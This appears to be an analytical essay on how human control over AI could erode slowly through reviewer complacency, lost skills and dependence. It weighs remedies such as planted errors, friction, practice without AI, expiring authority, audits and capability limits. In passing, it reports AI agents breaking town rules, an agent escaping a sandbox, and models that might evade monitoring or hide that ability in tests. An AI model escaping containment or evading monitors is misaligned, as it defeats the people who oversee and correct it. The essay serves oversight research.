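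Uncertainty about the annual hazard can also make a loss of control within a century less likely than the average hazard suggests. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI poses no such risk and a 50% chance that the hazard is 2% a year. The average is 1% a year, and a hazard known to be 1% would give a 63% chance of a loss within a century. Here the chance is only 43%, because it can't exceed the 50% chance that the risk exists.

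The hazard would fall if people removed causes of failure faster than new systems and new handovers of authority to AI added them. Better tests could achieve this, and so could a pause in extending AI's authority. The hazard would rise if each year's handovers made recovery harder and fewer people could judge the results. If it grew by 5% a year, it would take about 14 years to double, which is slow enough to miss.

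### Early loss and late loss

Control could be lost early and suddenly, early but gradually, or only after a century of apparent success. An early sudden loss requires a system that has aims its developer didn't intend and can defeat its developer's safeguards, but the rest of society need not have adopted it. In an early gradual loss, AI improves and spreads quickly, and competition pushes organisations from using it for assistance to depending on it fully within perhaps 20 years. People would probably see incidents during that time, but would have little time to rebuild what they had given up.

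A late loss of control can happen only if the world avoids both early ones. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, and companies build one in 2027 anyway, a century of apparent success is unlikely to begin. If agents still can't do good open-ended research at the end of 2028, without any deliberate slowdown, the dates in their forecast from November 2026 were too early, and a gradual loss becomes more plausible relative to a sudden one.

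Very little in the slow scenario needs a hundred years. The code reviewers' approvals rose by half in seven months. A trait that takes 100 generations of models to spread would need a century at one generation a year, but only 25 years if developers replaced their models every three months. The slowest step is the retirement of everyone who learned their work without AI, which takes about 45 years in a stable profession and less in a shrinking one. A slow loss of control therefore seems more likely to take two to five decades than a full century.

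Loss of control could still take a century if people managed the early decades well. Laws might require human decisions in courts and hospitals, or governments might agree to limit how fast developers build more capable systems. Control would then be lost only as these arrangements gradually decayed, and the people in charge would have a longer record of success to reassure them than they would in a faster loss.

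### Whether more time makes the world safer

Extra years give researchers time to find faults and governments time to write rules. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, although they object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake. Commercial flying shows how much learning can reduce risk. Worldwide, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell by an average of roughly 7% a year, faster than the falling hazard in the table.

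Airlines learned from visible accidents that investigators could usually explain. The industry survived each crash, so it could apply the lesson to the next aircraft. If the main danger from AI is a gradual loss of the ability to correct it, there may be no distinct accident to investigate.

A long run of success can also lead people to take larger risks. In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed out that major bridge failures had come about 30 years apart, including the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. In their account, engineers introduced a type of bridge with great care, then stretched the design as it kept working, until a bridge failed because of something that had not mattered in smaller ones. Thirty years is about long enough for engineers who remembered the original limits to retire.

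A few famous bridge collapses are weak evidence for a regular cycle, but they show that a profession can learn from its failures and still become complacent. After each collapse, engineers got better at preventing that kind of failure while growing too confident about other kinds. They could repeat this pattern because society can investigate and rebuild after a bridge falls, which might not be possible after a loss of control over AI.

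Some observations would help show which effect is stronger. If time is making AI safer, reviewers should catch a growing share of the faults that testers plant, and incidents with the same cause should stop recurring. Organisations should also still manage when they practise working without AI, even after years of relying on it. If success is making people complacent, reviewers would catch fewer planted faults, managers would cut inspection budgets after quiet years, and practice without AI would get shorter or stop. A fall in reported incidents would fit either explanation, because people also report fewer incidents when they check less.

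These signs could appear decades before a loss. If testers planted 200 faults a year and the share that reviewers caught fell from 80% to 60% over a decade, the drop would be far too large to be due to chance.

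## What could keep trust in line with evidence

People can stop a slow decline in oversight more easily if they measure it and agree in advance what they will do about it. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many ways to do this, but few have been tried on AI agents for even a year, and each could weaken over several decades.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Yu and colleagues found that code reviewers approved more of agents' work as they gained experience. They suggest three remedies, none of which they tested: rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their own approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later.

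Rotation stops one person from reviewing so much AI work that approval becomes a habit. In the study, among reviewers who dealt with more than one agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Copilot (9.8 points), Codex (9.4) and Devin (8.7). This suggests that reviewers may carry the habit from one agent to the next. If so, moving them between agents will do little, and they need time away from reviewing AI work altogether. The comparison rests on only 75 reviewer-agent pairings, though, and the approval rate for the ten Cursor pairings fell. Rotation also brings in people who know the project less well. After a few decades, it might only replace one inattentive reviewer with another, because the whole profession would have relaxed.

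Auditing long runs of approvals works best when rejections are common. A reviewer who normally approves 42% of changes has about one chance in 6,000 of approving any given ten in a row, so a run that long is worth investigating. But if an agent's work deserves approval 97% of the time, even a perfect reviewer has a 22% chance of approving 50 in a row. As agents improve, long runs become normal and auditors learn less from them.

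Employers can measure detection directly by planting errors, then use the result to estimate an agent's true failure rate from the rate reviewers report. If reviewers report failures in 0.4% of actions but catch only 20 of 100 planted errors that are about as hard to spot as real ones, the true rate is about 2%, or between 1.4% and 3% after allowing for chance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers give reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or retraining.

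Airports have long used this method. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught them. The method may also keep screeners alert, because it makes targets less rare. In a laboratory version of baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

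Of the remedies for reviewers, this one best reveals slow change, provided the planted test cases stay similar in difficulty. Reviewers learn to recognise old cases, so testers have to write new ones, and a falling catch rate could then mean that the new cases are harder. Testers could check for this by keeping some old cases secret and trying them on new reviewers years later.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for subtler signs, such as reviewers who spend no longer on complex work than on simple work, or who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. Reviewers who know their employer times them can also leave a page open without reading it.

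### Deliberate friction

Friction means making people think before they accept an AI system's answer. A program might have users wait, record their own answer first, or say what evidence would change their mind.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three kinds of friction in an experiment with 199 people. Participants who faced friction relied less on wrong AI advice than those who just saw the advice with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Friction also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, and reviewers in the second group may need it more.

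A short experiment can't show how people will respond to their thousandth prompt. They may learn to type any answer that gets them past the question, just as they learn to click "approve". Companies also have a reason to remove a feature that customers dislike, especially if a rival's product works without it. An employer that wants friction may have to insist on it and reserve it for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

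Mitchell and colleagues point out that some remedies don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time. Breaks, rotation, planted errors, later audits and assigning the review to someone who gains nothing from an approval all still work when a reviewer is tired. Questions added as friction lack this advantage, because the tired reviewer has to answer them.

### Regular practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI so they keep their skills. Aviation has the most experience with this. In 2013 the US aviation regulator found an increase in handling errors and urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Pilots also have to pass regular simulator tests. Yet when Casner and colleagues tested experienced airline pilots, most made serious mistakes navigating without the flight computer. Practice protects only the skills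 it includes, so someone has to keep reviewing which skills an emergency would require.

Practising without AI reduces output less than it may seem to. Suppose an accountant works without AI one day in 20. This reduces their output by 2.5% if AI makes them twice as productive, and by 4.5% if it makes them ten times as productive. However good AI becomes, the loss can't exceed 5%, the share of time spent practising.

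If employers score these practice days the same way every year, they will also have a baseline for how well people work without AI, which is otherwise lost once nobody does. A slow loss of skill would then show up as a falling score. But managers under pressure to save money may shorten the practice or make it easier, which would raise the scores while skills declined.

Practice can maintain a skill, but trainees have to acquire it first. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought the requirement back in 2015 because of worries about attacks on satellite navigation. Many older officers had learned the method, and it still worked. A profession that waited 60 years to resume training might have no teachers left, and the work itself might be very different by then.

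### Authority that expires

Once an office has handed a task to an AI system, anyone who wants to take the task back usually has to make the case for change. With an expiry date, the system's authority ends after, say, five years unless the people responsible renew it, so those who want to keep the system have to show that it still works.

Laws that expire have a mixed record. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave the government new surveillance powers, and Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The expiry dates forced legislators to vote, but at the first serious review, in 2006, they made 14 of the provisions permanent. They renewed the other two several times, until those lapsed in 2020.

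An expiry date on an AI system's authority also doesn't make it easier to go back to working without the system. A tax office that could no longer collect taxes without its AI system would renew the system's authority however badly it performed. The office has a choice about renewal only if it has another working way to collect taxes.

Fallbacks can be cheaper than keeping the whole old organisation. If the tax office in the earlier example always kept 125 of its 1,000 examiners to train newcomers, it could return to full strength in six years, or in four if it kept 250. For the first few months, a crude substitute might be enough, such as charging everyone the same tax as last year.

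Offices would have to test their fallbacks by using them. A government could require each office to work successfully for a week without its AI system before each renewal, and record how long the switch took and how much work went undone. If the switch took two days in the first year and two weeks 20 years later, the office had clearly become more dependent on the system. These drills can become a formality if managers announce them long in advance or leave out the hardest work. They also disrupt services, so each government would be tempted to leave the next full drill to its successor.

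### Reporting incidents and tracking trends

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses. The regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations if people report them promptly. This reveals problems that would otherwise stay hidden. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often mistakes happen.

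A similar system for AI could reveal faults that recur across companies, but it would be much worse at revealing a slow loss of control. Someone can report that an agent deleted a database, but there is no particular day on which a ministry becomes unable to work without AI. People also stop reporting things that have come to seem normal.

Tracking trends requires regular measurement, even when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has released its first figures and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have, so they can check safety practices and report incidents.

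Twenty years of comparable figures could show slow changes that are hard to see in a single set. Companies would have to keep their definitions the same as the technology changes, and keep publishing even when the results are embarrassing. Outside evaluators can help with both, although evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it.

### Groups of agents

Owners need to test whole groups of agents as well as single models. They should test each group at the size it will run, because small groups can behave differently from large ones. The tests should include copies of working agents with their memories intact. A company that repeated these tests every few months could notice new behaviors spreading.

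Who could run these tests depends on who owns the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. If one organisation owns all the agents, it can test and stop the whole group. If several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, none of them can do this alone, and their interests may conflict. If agents meet on the open internet, no central authority governs them. For example, a bank can thoroughly test its own loan agents, but it can't inspect the agents its customers use to apply for loans.

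Reid and colleagues also warn that some oversight methods rely on features of current models that may not last. Agents now write many of their messages in ordinary language, which people and monitoring software can read. If the messages gradually became harder to understand, oversight would weaken without any single failure. Testers could look for this by regularly asking people to explain a sample of messages and checking their answers.

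Owners can also put restrictions into an agent's environment rather than its instructions, which work only if the agent follows them. The towns in *Emergence World*, for example, had rules against theft and arson, and agents in several towns broke them. But a payment system that rejects large transfers will reject them whatever the agent has in its memory, so changes in the agent's character matter less.

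These restrictions can fail too. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain it. That failure was sudden, and people noticed it. Restrictions can also erode slowly as staff grant exceptions for good reasons and forget to remove them. If a company grants 20 exceptions a year and removes 15, it will have 250 after 50 years. Counting the exceptions would reveal the trend, and giving each one an expiry date would help reverse it.

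Restrictions on individual actions can't prevent every harm caused by a group of AI agents. When agents match each other's prices without exchanging messages, each price may be legal. Someone has to watch the whole market, which is usually a regulator's job.

### Laws in Europe and the United States

Several laws now require parts of these remedies. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard the system's output. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and lending. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties. Laws in New York and Illinois apply to developers of the most advanced models. The details below come from The Paypers for the New York law and Morrison Foerster for the Illinois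 law.

| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Human oversight, among other duties | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
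| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

The European duties come closest to addressing misplaced trust, because they mention automation bias and apply to AI systems in everyday use. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could appoint a trained overseer who has full power to overrule its system but might not have noticed a mistake in years. Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring companies to plant errors and report how many their overseers catch.

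Incident reporting rules, with deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days, are designed for sudden events. California's law also defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A slow loss of control might never produce such an incident. The published frameworks could cover gradual risks, but developers largely decide what goes into them.

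The yearly audits in Illinois have the best chance of revealing slow change, if auditors compare each year with earlier ones and test whether safeguards work. Auditors who check only that a developer followed its own procedures could approve it every year while its safeguards slowly weaken. Auditors may also come to rely on AI, and would then need their own tests with planted errors.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million annual revenue of the smallest developer the law covers. None of the three state laws covers the tax offices and banks that hand decisions to AI. The EU's delay shows that legislators can also weaken a safeguard before it takes effect.

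### A limit on how capable AI becomes

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that the reason to build AI is to give people more power over their lives, and that this also justifies limits. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that the proposal doesn't say where that limit should lie, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

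An agreement like this needs a shared measure of ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed perplexity eight days earlier and published OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the methods developers use to build AI products mostly draw on the intelligence gained by learning to predict text.

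Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but identified three drawbacks, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). First, developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever a model gains from that stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's overall measure of ability (137 against 149), so a limit based on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Second, developers could change their training to raise the measured loss without making the model weaker. Third, a limit on the earlier stage of training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models with unintended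 aims.

Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people need to know about control, but they are harder to keep comparable over time. A model that can evade monitoring might also be able to hide that ability in a test.

A fixed limit on perplexity could hide slow gains in ability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared downloadable models from different dates that had the same perplexity. Their scores on an index of ability rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Five years of gains would take almost ten, and perplexity, the measure meant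 to warn people, would not change during that time.

Even with a perfect measure of ability, a limit on what AI can do would address only part of the slow scenario, because control also depends on how much people let AI do. A government could hand its whole tax system to a model well below any limit the developers might choose. Limits would give people more time, which is valuable if they use it to test systems and preserve skills, but could also reassure them that someone else was managing the danger.

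### The cost of too little trust

Trusting AI too little also leads to deaths and financial losses. People made a similar mistake with flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many Americans drove long distances even though flying was still safer. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the next year as a result.

In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) found about six cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists used AI, compared with five when two radiologists read each scan as usual. AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. Finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer women will die, but a hospital that rejected the tool on principle could be putting patients at risk.

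Bad experiences can make people too distrustful. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better. One widely reported AI accident could have the same effect on a whole industry.

More checking is therefore not always better, because every unnecessary check takes time and tires the reviewer, who may then miss something important. Planted errors can help here too. If an agent rarely fails and reviewers catch almost nothing of consequence, an employer can reasonably give the agent more freedom and move the reviewers to riskier work. A regulator that only ever added checks would be ignoring evidence, as would one that only ever removed them.

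The two mistakes differ in how easily people can reverse them. A hospital that is too cautious can adopt AI next year, although it can't undo the harm to patients in the meantime. A hospital that has lost every doctor able to read a scan unaided may need a decade to train more. A hospital could guard against both risks by using AI on every scan now, while still having radiologists record their own opinion on one scan in 50 before they see the AI's.
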